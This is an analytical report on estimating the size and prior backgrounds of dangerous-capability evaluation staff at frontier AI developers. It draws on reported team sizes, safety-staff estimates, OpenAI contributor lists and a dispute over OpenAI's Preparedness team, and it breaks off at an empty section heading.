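# Estimating the size and prior backgrounds of evaluation staff at frontier AI developers

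## Who counts as evaluation staff

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They employ people to test whether a new model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or doing AI research on its own. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations, and evaluation staff are the employees whose main work is to design, build, run or interpret them. There appears to be no complete public count of these staff, nor any public account of where they worked before, so estimates of either have to rely on indirect records such as credits, author lists, job postings and professional profiles.

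Staff numbers can help show whether a company is able to test its models properly, which matters because the results decide how it handles them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level on its own scale, in an upcoming model. It confirmed the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model, GPT-6 Astra. By then it had encrypted the model's files and begun monitoring everything the model did inside the company. A developer with too few evaluators might reach such a judgement late, or get it wrong. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published in September 2026, outside reviewers found it concerning that Anthropic had built no new automated tests for novel chemical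 and biological weapons since at least 28 May. A staff count would help to show whether a gap like that comes from a shortage of people or from a choice about priorities.

The other reason is the supply of safety researchers. Evaluation teams may be filling up with people who used to work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their makers intend) or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). If so, growth in testing leaves fewer people to do that research. If the recruits are mostly biologists and security engineers from outside the field, the effect is much smaller.

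### What the work involves

An evaluation starts with threat modelling, which means deciding who might misuse a model, for what purpose, and which obstacle the model would have to remove for them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on safety tests and safeguards that Anthropic published with the model, describes two chemical and biological threats. A model has "CB-1" capability if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It has "CB-2" capability if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

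Next, someone has to turn the threat into scored tasks. For CB-1, Anthropic built two long virology tasks with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science, and it treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Tasks become less useful as models improve. The April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, left out the tests on which an older model had already reached the ceiling. By September Anthropic also planned to retire a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, because it doubted that a good score meant the design would work biologically. Developers therefore need to keep building tasks, which takes people who know both the science and the models.

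Running the model takes engineering. Staff test several snapshots from different points in training, often including a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. They give the models search and research tools, study their failures and rewrite the prompts, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability and not a poor set-up. They then grade the results, run studies with human participants and write the case for whether the model has crossed a threshold.

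One exercise in the Mythos 5.1 card involved most of these jobs. Anthropic and an outside firm, Frontier Design Group, paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using large language models (LLMs) and gave the teams 16 hours to plan how to make crops resistant to a hypothetical engineered strain of the rice blast fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists, to test whether the model made up for missing expertise. It largely did, as graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. However, specialists still caught technical problems that the model missed.

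The table lists the kinds of workers such an exercise needs. Anthropic describes the participants, the graders and the outside firm. How the remaining work was divided is an inference from what the exercise required.

| Kind of worker | Part in the exercise | Probable employer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modellers | Decide what would be evidence of CB-2 capability | Anthropic |
| Exercise designers | Write the scenario, the rules and the scoring scheme | Frontier Design Group and Anthropic |
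| Engineers | Prepare the model snapshot and its tools | Anthropic |
| Biologists | Produce the plans | Outside participants |
| LLM experts | Help the biologists to use the model | Not stated |
| Graders | Score every plan | Independent experts |
| Analysts and writers | Interpret the scores and write the system card | Anthropic |

Perhaps half of these roles would go to evaluation staff and the rest to outsiders, whose numbers can also grow quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, described two scenarios with 16 participants each. The number of participants had risen several-fold in about two months, but this is not evidence that Anthropic hired any evaluators.

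Many safety tests fall outside the definition because they measure a model's behaviour or safeguards, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation measures what the model could do if nothing held it back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how the model responds to conversations about self-harm, whether it keeps to stricter limits with teenagers, and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its refusals. The same engineer may do both kinds of work, testing a model's knowledge of viruses one week and its refusals to share that knowledge the next. People who do either kind belong to a wider group, safety staff, which also includes those working on alignment, interpretability and sometimes policy or content moderation.

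### The teams that do it

Anthropic's best-known evaluation group is the Frontier Red Team, which it lists separately from its Alignment, Interpretability and Societal Impacts teams. Anthropic says the team stress-tests AI systems to learn the full extent of their capabilities, and analyzes cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. The team's blog also covers biosecurity.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness team, which tests for biological, chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the company disbanded the team in July 2026, but the work continues regardless, as the September rating of Astra shows. In 2024, Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety group that built and ran dangerous capability evaluations within its wider safety and alignment organisation. Meta and xAI each published a risk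 framework in 2025 that calls for similar tests, but counting evaluation staff at either company may require identifying who does the work rather than looking for a named team.

Even a clear team name is an imperfect guide to who works on evaluations. The Frontier Red Team's recent output includes a cryptographic proof system for language models, an investigation into the origins of a widely used standard for digital signatures, and a free service that finds flaws in open-source software. These are security projects, not dangerous capability evaluations. Anthropic also notes that other teams occasionally publish on the Frontier Red Team's blog, so an author there may not belong to the team.

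### Three ways to count

Three definitions are in reach, and they can give quite different answers for the same company:

- The team count is the number of people in a named evaluation team, whatever they do all day.
- The main-work count is the number of employees who spend more than half their time on dangerous capability evaluations, whatever their team. This is the definition of evaluation staff given above.
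- The FTE count adds up all the employee time that goes into evaluations and expresses it in full-time equivalents. Two people at half time make one FTE.

A hypothetical company has a 30-person "Frontier Risk" team. Twelve members work only on evaluations, while the other 18 mostly build safeguards and spend a fifth of their time on evaluations. Six security engineers in another department spend three-quarters of their time building hacking tests, and 40 researchers around the company each spend a tenth of their year helping with evaluations before releases.

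| Group | People | Share of time | Team count | Main-work count | FTE count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team members, evaluations only | 12 | 100% | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Team members, mostly safeguards | 18 | 20% | 18 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Security engineers elsewhere | 6 | 75% | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Researchers who help before releases | 40 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 76 | | 30 | 18 | 24.1 |

All three totals are correct. The team count and the main-work count have only 12 people in common, so a study of backgrounds would describe two rather different groups depending on which count it used. A record of everyone who helped, such as the credits OpenAI published for its o1 model, could in principle include all 76 people.

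The FTE count is the best of the three for judging capacity because it measures effort, but it is also the hardest to get because it requires knowing how people divide their time. The team count is the easiest to get when a company publishes a figure or staff name the team on their profiles. The main-work count is in between, since a job title or a run of papers often gives a fair idea of someone's main work but rarely shows the exact share of time they spend on it.

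Headcount, the number of people in a group on a given date whatever share of their time they give it, can exaggerate effort enormously when the stints are short. In the Mythos Preview card Anthropic described a trial in which biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had an older Claude model and 12 had Mythos Preview, and graders scored each protocol on a 96-point scale with 18 possible critical failures. Each participant had 16 hours. The 28 people therefore worked 448 hours at most, which at 1,800 hours to a working year is a quarter of one FTE. (Adding up all the arms of the trial would give 33, but the last five "participants" were runs of the model working without a human.)

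Short assignments for employees raise the same problem. Anthropic had its internal STEM Fellows help red-team Mythos 5.1, which means deliberately trying to get dangerous help from the model. If this was a brief assignment, their hours should be included in the FTE count, but they should be left out of the main-work count.

### Dates, turnover and contractors

A count also needs a date. The number of people in post on one day is a stock, and the numbers who join or leave over a period are flows. Suppose the invented company has 18 evaluation staff, counted by main work, on 1 January, and that seven people start and four leave during the year. On 31 December it has 18 + 7 − 4 = 21, but 25 different people held the job at some point, and a list compiled from that year's papers could include all of them. The net growth of three comes from 11 separate moves. Some of those moves may not be publicly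 visible, because an employee can become an evaluator without changing team or title, by gradually spending more time on the work.

Stocks and flows can also give opposite impressions of where staff come from. Suppose 12 of the original 18 moved from other teams in the company and six came from outside, while six of the seven newcomers came from outside. Outsiders then make up a third of the January team but 86% of the year's recruits. Any estimate of staff backgrounds therefore has to state which group it describes.

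An estimate should count contractors separately from employees. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house, but it also uses crowd workers from data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and external evaluators such as METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. None of these people are Anthropic employees. The records also include people who never worked on the model. For one test of biological design, Anthropic compares its models with 57 people whom the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics has tested on the same task since 2018, years before the models existed.

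Leaving out contractors makes the staff count cleaner but a less accurate measure of how much testing a developer can do. A developer that outsources task building and grading can test as much as one that does everything in-house, with far fewer evaluators on its payroll. Comparing companies by employee counts alone will therefore tend to favour those that do the work in-house.

### Where a person came from

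An evaluator can reach the job by one of three routes:

- an internal transfer from a safety team, such as alignment or interpretability;
- an internal transfer from a capabilities team, meaning a team whose main work is to make models more able, for example in pre-training or reasoning research;
- an external hire, when the person joined the company to do evaluation work.

A few people fit none of these, such as a security engineer who used to protect the company's own network or a lawyer who moves into threat modelling. They are internal transfers, but from neither kind of team, and counting them separately is more honest than forcing them into a category.

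It is harder to decide how far back to look when classifying someone's background. A person might train as a virologist, spend four years on pre-training at a rival developer, join a new company's alignment team and move to evaluations eight months later. Classified by last job, they are an internal transfer from a safety team; by last employer, a hire from a competitor; and by longest job, a capabilities researcher. A company that wanted them for their knowledge of viruses would probably think of them as a biologist.

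The three-way classification uses each person's last job before they began evaluation work. This suits the question of whether evaluation draws people away from other safety research, since the last job is the one left vacant. But it can overstate the loss. The person in the example had spent only eight months on the alignment team, so alignment research lost less than the label suggests. It can also understate the loss, because an external hire may come from a safety non-profit or a university alignment group. The field then loses a safety researcher even though the company's own safety teams do not. Judging whether an evaluation team has the right expertise requires looking at its members' whole careers.

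Reorganisations blur the categories further. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. After such a merger, only someone's team or project, not their division, shows whether they came from safety or capabilities work. People also move from evaluation to capabilities work. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, an earlier head of preparedness, to a role related to AI reasoning in 2024, according to *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). An evaluator who makes such a move and later returns would count, by last job, as a transfer from a capabilities team, despite their earlier evaluation work.

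## Figures given by companies, insiders and reporters

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team appears to be the only evaluation team of public size at a frontier developer, and it was last reported to have about 15 members. The other published figures cover wider groups: the safety staff of four companies, everyone in the world who works on AI safety, or a company's entire staff. These figures can set rough limits on the number of evaluators only when it is clear who was counted, and the sources often leave that unclear.

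### The Frontier Red Team

In December 2024, Sam Schechner of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the team had grown to 11 people, according to a summary on the news site Ben's Bites. Nine months later, Goldman (2025) described a group of about 15 researchers in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*. Graham (2025), who has led the team since 2022, referred to "a team of 15 researchers and dozens of external contractors" in a CV sent to Congress in December 2025.

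The match between the last two figures adds little evidence, because Goldman interviewed Graham and may have got the number from him. Graham is in a good position to know the team's size. But his CV describes a job that began in November 2022, and the number may be the team's size in December 2025 or when he last updated the CV.

Fifteen is the size of the whole team, not the number of evaluation staff. Goldman reports that Anthropic expects the team to publicise its findings as well as run tests, so some of its members' time goes into talks and articles. Still, the team was central to Anthropic's testing in 2025, since its assessments led the company to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model.

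The contractors make a bigger difference to the team's capacity. "Dozens" could mean anywhere from 24 to 60 people. Twenty-four contractors each working a tenth of the year would add 2.4 FTE. Sixty working full time would add 60 FTE, giving the team five times the capacity its headcount suggests. Graham may also have meant all the contractors the team had used since 2022, in which case far fewer worked for it at any one time.

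There seems to be no later headcount for the Frontier Red Team alone. In March 2026 Anthropic combined it with two other research teams, Societal Impacts and Economic Research, in a new group called the Anthropic Institute. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the Institute at around 30 people. If all three teams moved over whole, the Frontier Red Team had fewer than 30 members. If it still had 15, the other two teams and the Institute's first outside recruits made up the rest. However, The Decoder describes the staff as drawn from the three teams, which could mean that some members stayed behind and that the team had 30 or more. Anthropic's statement that it was "bringing together and expanding" the teams suggests that they moved whole.

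The earlier figures allow a rough projection of the team's size in December 2026. Growth from 11 people in December 2024 to 15 in December 2025 is 36%, and another year at that rate would give 20. If the team had already reached 15 by the time of Goldman's article, it was growing at about 51% a year, which would give 25. Goldman's "about 15" could also have been 13 or 17, which widens the range to 17–35. A guess of 20 to 25 is reasonable, but it assumes that moving into the Institute did not change how fast the team hired.

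### Safety staff at four developers

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, gave a much larger number in her March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). In what she called a rough estimate of staffing in "safety-oriented roles", she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. She argued that AI companies spend far more on making their systems powerful. These figures are second-hand, from Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*.

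According to Mentat, Olson's count did not define a safety role or explain its method. Mentat also mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but these figures may come from other reports. If they are part of Olson's count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

The 373 cannot be used as a count of evaluation staff. Mentat points out that alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety (enforcing a product's rules on its users) are different jobs, and that a count of "safety" staff might include all or only some of them. The four companies had about 37 evaluation staff if a tenth of the 373 mainly tested for dangerous capabilities, and about 124 if a third did. The published figures give no basis for choosing between these estimates.

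373 is not a safe upper limit either. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team sat in the company's policy division in 2025, while its other safety and security teams came under the technical leadership. A count of safety researchers on the technical side of the company would have missed its best-known evaluators. A count based on job titles could also miss evaluators whose titles do not mention safety, such as biologists and security engineers.

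The percentage is even harder to interpret than the number of safety staff, because it falls whenever a company hires people for other work, such as sales. Suppose Anthropic had 3,000 employees when Olson made her count and then grew to 5,300 without hiring any safety staff, while the other three companies stayed the same size. The total would rise from 11,000 to 13,300 and the safety share would drop from 3.4% to 2.8%, even though as many people were testing models as before.

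### The worldwide estimate

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, posted in September 2025, estimates that AI safety work worldwide employs about 600 FTE in technical roles, such as interpretability and the safety of language models, and about 500 in non-technical roles, such as policy and advocacy. The technical figure is based on a list of 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, and the non-technical figure on a list of 49. McAleese had made a similar estimate in 2022.

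McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he described as an intuitive guess. For large developers such as Google DeepMind, he also used research agendas and outputs to estimate how many people were behind the work the company described. He counted teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated 30 full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind.

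This approach suits research teams, which publish most of what they do. It probably works less well for evaluators, whose work often appears only as a few results in a system card. Ten people might spend months building virology tasks that produce two published scores, and an estimate based on papers would barely count them. It is also unclear whether McAleese would have treated a team that only ran tests as technical safety research.

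Several readers thought McAleese had counted too few people. One believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members. Another was surprised by the small figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating staff numbers at companies that had grown quickly, and that large numbers of staff who sometimes worked on safety could add significantly to the total.

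Another reader pointed out that in 2022 McAleese had put the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, but his 2025 data showed more than 100 for the same year. The reader suspected that each update added people whom earlier counts had missed, and suggested that, if past revisions were a guide, the true figure was 50–100% higher than the 2025 total, or between 900 and 1,200.

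McAleese attributed the change to including more organisations, which fits the reader's suspicion, and to a new method of filling in past years. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew in a straight line to its current size. In 2025 he gave every organisation its current size for every year since its founding. An organisation founded in 2015 that has ten people in 2025 counts as two people in 2016 under the old method and ten under the new one. The new method would therefore raise the 2016 figure even if no one were missing from the 2025 figure. Some undercount is likely, given what readers said about the developers, but the revision to 2016 is weak evidence for one as large as 50–100%.

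The new method also affects the growth rate. McAleese found that technical FTE had grown by 21% a year, but nearly all of that growth comes from new organisations, because no organisation in his data ever changes size. For example, his data lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010, when the company was founded. The 21% is not a growth rate for evaluation staff, because it leaves out hiring by existing companies, which is how a developer's evaluation team would normally expand.

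The lists also overcounted in places. One non-profit, Apart Research, appeared twice, with 10 FTE and 40 FTE, and McAleese agreed to remove the duplicate. An employee of another listed organisation, CFI, thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTE worked on questions specific to the governance of very advanced AI. The same employee asked why the lists included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. But someone else had commented on the figure for Anthropic, so it is unclear which developers the totals cover.

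### Departures, growth rates and payrolls

Some figures describe a change in a group without establishing its size. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, 14 of about 30 safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. The figure is second-hand, and OpenAI has not defined the group. It also covers only departures. About 16 of the original researchers would have remained, but OpenAI could have ended the year with more safety researchers than it started with if it hired enough new ones.

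Google DeepMind's safety researchers have published growth rates for their group without giving its size, which makes the rates hard to use. Growth of a third would mean 10 new people if the group started at McAleese's figure of 30, and 20 if it started at 60. Even an accurate count of the recruits would not show how many tested models and how many worked on interpretability.

Company totals rest on firmer evidence. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and a company can be sued over false statements in such a document. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took its figure of 5,300 employees on 30 September from that filing. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *Anthropic*, last updated on 18 May, put the total at around 3,000. If both figures are right, Anthropic added more than 500 people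 a month between those dates. That is possible, but the lower figure may already have been out of date in May.

A company's total headcount puts only a loose limit on its number of evaluators. The Anthropic Institute's 30 people in March were about 1% of the 3,000 employees that Palazzolo reported in May, so the Frontier Red Team was probably a smaller share. Dividing the team's 15 members by a headcount of 5,300 gives 0.3%, but the two numbers are at least nine months apart and the team may have grown in between. Accounts filed in the UK can offer slightly more detail, because larger companies there must publish their average number of employees by category. However, the directors choose the categories, and one called "research" would combine evaluators with other research staff.

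### How the figures compare

The table runs from the narrowest groups to the widest.

| Group counted | Date | Figure | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Red Team | December 2024 | 11 people | *Wall Street Journal*, via Ben's Bites | Not stated |
| Frontier Red Team | September 2025 | About 15 researchers | Goldman | Reporting, including an interview with the team's head |
| Frontier Red Team | December 2025 | 15 researchers, plus dozens of contractors | Graham | Statement by the team's head |
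| Anthropic Institute | March 2026 | Around 30 people | The Decoder | Not stated |
| OpenAI safety researchers | 2024 | About 30, of whom 14 left | Longterm Wiki | Not stated |
| Safety staff at four developers | March 2026 | About 373 of more than 11,000 | Olson, via Mentat | Undisclosed |
| Non-technical AI safety, worldwide | September 2025 | About 500 FTE | McAleese, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Staff pages, LinkedIn, published work and judgement |
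| Technical AI safety, worldwide | September 2025 | About 600 FTE | McAleese, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | The same, with research agendas for large developers |
| All Anthropic employees | May 2026 | Around 3,000 | Palazzolo | Not stated |
| All Anthropic employees | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | EconoTimes | Company filing |

Differences in definition probably explain more of the variation than hiring does. Longterm Wiki reports that 16 safety researchers remained at OpenAI after the 2024 departures, while Mentat reports about 200 safety staff there in 2026. The smaller number probably covers a few research teams, and the larger one includes people who build safeguards, enforce usage rules or work on policy. This is much more likely than a twelvefold increase in safety staff in about two years.

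The estimates by Olson and McAleese are just as hard to reconcile. Her 373 people at four companies would be 62% of his 604 technical FTE worldwide, even though his total covers 67 active organisations and includes only 30 FTE at Google DeepMind. Six months of hiring could account for some of the gap. But if Olson's "safety-oriented roles" include policy and trust and safety, many of her 373 would not qualify for McAleese's technical list. It would therefore be meaningless to subtract one estimate from the other to find, for example, how many safety researchers work outside the big developers.

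The Frontier Red Team is the only evaluation team with figures for more than one date. Those figures cover a single company, and multiplying them by three to include OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be unreliable because companies divide the work differently. Goldman notes that red-teaming at those two companies is closer to technical security and research, where it may be harder to separate from other work.

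### The Preparedness dispute

Reorganisations make counting by team harder still. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Other outlets based articles on that report, including *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process* (Dent, 2026) and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). On 18 August TNW added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when TNW published the denial.

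The two accounts overlap considerably. The *Financial Times* reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cyber, and TNW says this is not in dispute. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The remaining disagreement may be largely about what counts as a team. Preparedness may well no longer exist if a team needs its own head and its own place in the organisation, but OpenAI can reasonably say it does if a team is a set of people doing related work under a common senior manager.

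The difference between the two accounts greatly affects a headcount. Neither side gave the team's size, so suppose it had 30 members, all working mainly on dangerous capability evaluations, and that OpenAI moved ten into each of three existing teams of 30. All 30 members of the original team would keep testing models under one account, while ten of them would switch to different work under the other.

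| What is counted | Before the move | After, if everyone keeps testing | After, if ten switch to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Preparedness team | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| People who mainly do evaluations | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Members of the three receiving teams | 90 | 120 | 120 |

Counting by team name would show OpenAI's evaluation staff falling from 30 to zero, whether the company had kept all of its evaluators or lost a third of them. Counting everyone in the receiving teams would give 120, at least four times the true number. Finding out how many evaluators remained would require information about what individual people do, which the organisation chart does not contain.

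The dispute would matter even if every evaluator had kept the same job. TNW sets out the case for each arrangement. Evaluators who sit with the people building the models can do their analysis alongside the engineering, while a central team's warnings are sometimes filed and forgotten. But no single team now sees all the risks together, and outsiders have no named group to hold responsible for a judgement. Staff inside a larger team may also come under pressure to help with its other projects. If each of the 30 evaluators in the example spent a fifth of their time on those projects, the company would lose six FTE of testing, although the number of evaluators would stay the same.

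A count based on team names can also rise when no one has been hired. In December 2026, six companies set deadlines for commitments they had made in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government from that September. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to form an internal team by 31 December to monitor model safety. The commitment, as Stan lists it, sets no minimum team size. A company might meet it by hiring people, regrouping existing staff or renaming an existing team, and monitoring model safety need not involve dangerous capability evaluations.

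## Contributor lists in system cards and model reports

Developers sometimes credit the people who worked on a new model, either in the system card or on a separate web page. These contributor lists let outsiders count the names themselves, remove repeats and compare one release with the next, instead of relying on a figure from a manager or a reporter.

The usefulness of a contributor list depends mainly on how it is arranged. OpenAI has sometimes grouped people by function, under headings such as "Safety Research" or "Legal", and sometimes put everyone in a single alphabetical list. A grouped list shows roughly who tested the model. An alphabetical list doesn't distinguish evaluators from lawyers or hardware engineers, so readers can count everyone on the project but not the evaluation staff.

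OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is an early example of grouping evaluation credits by task, with separate headings for work such as coding, vision and privacy evaluations. The headings show what people tested, but they spread evaluators over many small groups, and someone who worked on two tasks appears twice. Anyone counting evaluators from the report must first merge the groups and decide which tasks concerned dangerous capabilities.

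### The o1 credits

OpenAI's contributor page for o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, lists seventeen people under "Preparedness Evaluations", the company's name for its dangerous capability tests. This is one of seven groups in the safety half of the page. The other half covers the reasoning research that made the model more capable, and some people are credited in both.

| Safety group | People | Also credited in reasoning research |
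|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Evaluations | 17 | 3 |
| Safety Infrastructure | 17 | 0 |
| Safety Research | 14 | 4 |
| o1 Safety Leads | 8 | 4 |
| Safety Leadership | 7 | 3 |
| Internal Red Teaming | 4 | 3 |
| External Red Teaming | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 17 |

Nobody appears in two of the safety groups, so the total is 70 different people. Two of them share a first name and have nearly identical surnames, and a careless reader could count them as one person. Another person's surname has a hyphen in the research half of the page but not in the safety half, so exact matching would find 16 people credited in both halves instead of 17.

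The lowest reasonable total for evaluation staff is the 17 people under the evaluation heading. This leaves out Tejal Patwardhan, who is among the o1 safety leads. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) names her as preparedness lead for that model, so she probably belongs in the count, bringing it to 18. Adding both red-teaming groups gives a high total of 25. The full 70 are safety staff on the project, and counting them all as evaluators would overstate the total about fourfold.

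The number of evaluation staff among the people credited on o1 is probably closer to 18 than to 25. Three of the four internal red teamers are also credited for reasoning research, and one of them helped lead it, so red teaming was probably not their main job. The three people credited under external red teaming may have spent much of their time organising outside testers. Evaluations need that work, but whether it counts as running them depends on the definition used.

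Even the 17 may include people who spent much of their time on other work. The o1 system card (OpenAI, December 2024) includes QuantBench, a test of 25 reasoning questions from competitions that trading firms hold to find talent. The Preparedness team ran it to give a fuller picture of the model's abilities, but the results did not affect any risk ratings. Building such a test takes much the same skills as building a dangerous capability evaluation, and a contributor list does not show how many hours people spent on each.

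### Evaluators with research credits

Three of the 17 preparedness evaluators (18%) are also credited for reasoning research. All three are listed under "Contributors", below the "Foundational" and "Core" contributors. This suggests that they contributed less to the research than the people listed above them, though OpenAI does not explain how it assigned the ranks.

A person could earn both credits in several ways. An evaluator might build a software engineering test that researchers then use to check whether training is working. A researcher might help the evaluators get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model. Someone might also have changed jobs during the project. The page gives no dates or shares of time, so readers cannot tell which of these happened, or whether anyone moved from capabilities work to evaluation or the other way.

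A person's two credits may describe successive jobs rather than simultaneous ones. Aleksander Madry, for example, is credited both under "Safety Leadership" and among the supporting leaders of reasoning research, and he moved from preparedness to reasoning in 2024. The three evaluators may also have changed jobs, in either direction, or they may have split their time between the two.

The effect on capacity is small unless the other 14 also had large commitments elsewhere. If 14 people worked full-time on evaluations and three worked half-time, the group provided 15.5 FTE. If the three gave a tenth of their time, it provided 14.3. Removing the three from the headcount would be a mistake, since any of them could have spent most of the year on evaluations and a few weeks helping the researchers.

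The overlap is larger in other safety groups. Four of the 14 people in safety research (29%) have credits in reasoning research, as do four of the eight safety leads. This fits the idea that evaluation was more separate from capabilities work than safety research was, perhaps because teaching a model to behave safely is part of training it. But the groups are too small for much confidence, since one more shared name would raise the evaluators' figure to 24% and one fewer would lower the safety researchers' to 21%.

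### The GPT-4o system card

OpenAI published the GPT-4o card on 8 August 2024, four months before the o1 card. It lists 55 names under "System Card Contributions", more than three times as many as the o1 page lists under preparedness evaluations. But the heading covers every kind of contribution to the document, and comparing the names with other credits shows that the group is mixed.

| People under "System Card Contributions" | Number |
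|---|---|
| Preparedness evaluators on the o1 page | 12 |
| Others in the o1 page's safety groups | 12 |
| Co-authors of MLE-bench who are not on the o1 page | 5 |
| People also credited under legal or communications | 4 |
| The lead for the model's launch | 1 |
| Everyone else | 21 |
| Total | 55 |

MLE-bench tests whether a model can do machine learning engineering, and OpenAI used it on o1 to judge how well the model could act on its own. Its five co-authors were therefore doing evaluation work, at least for a time. Adding them to Patwardhan and the 12 evaluators from the o1 page gives 18 people with a clear link to evaluations. Some of the remaining 21 may also have been evaluators. But counting all 55 as evaluation staff would be wrong, because four of them are also credited with legal or communications work.

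The same card has another list, headed "Preparedness, Safety, Policy", with 45 people, counting only once a person printed as both a lead and a core contributor. Only nine of the o1 evaluators are on it. The two lists share 23 people and have 77 in total, so a researcher could get a count of 45, 55 or 77 from this one document before checking what any of these people did.

Twelve of o1's 17 evaluators are among the 55. At least one of the other five had probably been at OpenAI for much longer than four months, because the GPT-4 report, as cited in the o1 card, lists an author with the same initial and uncommon surname. Counting all five as new hires, and concluding that the team had grown by 42% in four months, would therefore probably be a mistake. Matching names this way works only for uncommon surnames, because the citation gives initials instead of first names, and an "M. Wang" could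 be any of several people.

The other four may also have been at the company already. OpenAI could have assigned them to o1 while their colleagues tested GPT-4o, or they could have been building tests that OpenAI did not use until later. The dates of the documents are also a poor guide to when people did the work. Outside experts tested GPT-4o from early March until late June 2024, so a card published in August credits work largely finished by the summer. Some of the five may well have been recruits, but establishing that would require their start dates.

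### Contractors and collaborators

It is also unclear whether the five MLE-bench authors were employees. OpenAI used their test on o1 and credited them on GPT-4o, but the o1 page lists none of them. They may have been contractors whom the company left off a staff list, or employees who had moved to another project. If all five were employees working mainly on evaluations, the best estimate for 2024 would rise from 18 to 23, and the high total from 25 to 30.

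OpenAI has also credited a group called "Preparedness Collaborators", a heading that is not on the o1 contributions page. The group includes both outside contractors and people who had worked at the company, and the GPT-4 report appears to list two of its members as authors. A "collaborator" could therefore be a contractor who never joined the company, a former employee who came back to finish a project, or someone employed during the work who left before publication. A staff count should include only the last of these, and only for the period before they left.

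A sensible rule is to count a collaborator as an employee only if another record, such as a professional profile, shows that they worked for the company at the time of the evaluation. This will miss some employees who have no public profile, but counting every collaborator would include people who helped without working for the company.

Other outsiders are easier to identify because the GPT-4o card thanks 97 red teamers by name, in a list separate from the staff credits. OpenAI reports that more than 100 external red teamers took part, so even this unusually full list omits a few. The card also gives the number in each of four phases of testing: 10, 30, 65 and 65. These add up to 170, so many people took part in more than one phase and the total counts them repeatedly.

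The ten people credited for Uhura, a set of tests in African languages, fall in between. One of them has nearly the same name as someone on OpenAI's contributor list for GPT-5, published a year later. The names alone are not enough to tell whether OpenAI later hired an outside researcher, an employee had worked with the outside group from the start, or these are two different people.

Outsiders can do a substantial amount of the work. In a post on external testing, OpenAI says it has third parties independently evaluate areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, review its testing methods, and try the model on real tasks from their field of expertise. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming with partners such as the UK's AI Security Institute. That is about 2.8 FTE for a year, a useful addition to a team of 18. But the figure may include hours worked by OpenAI's staff, so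 adding it to a staff total could count some of the work twice.

### Errors in both directions

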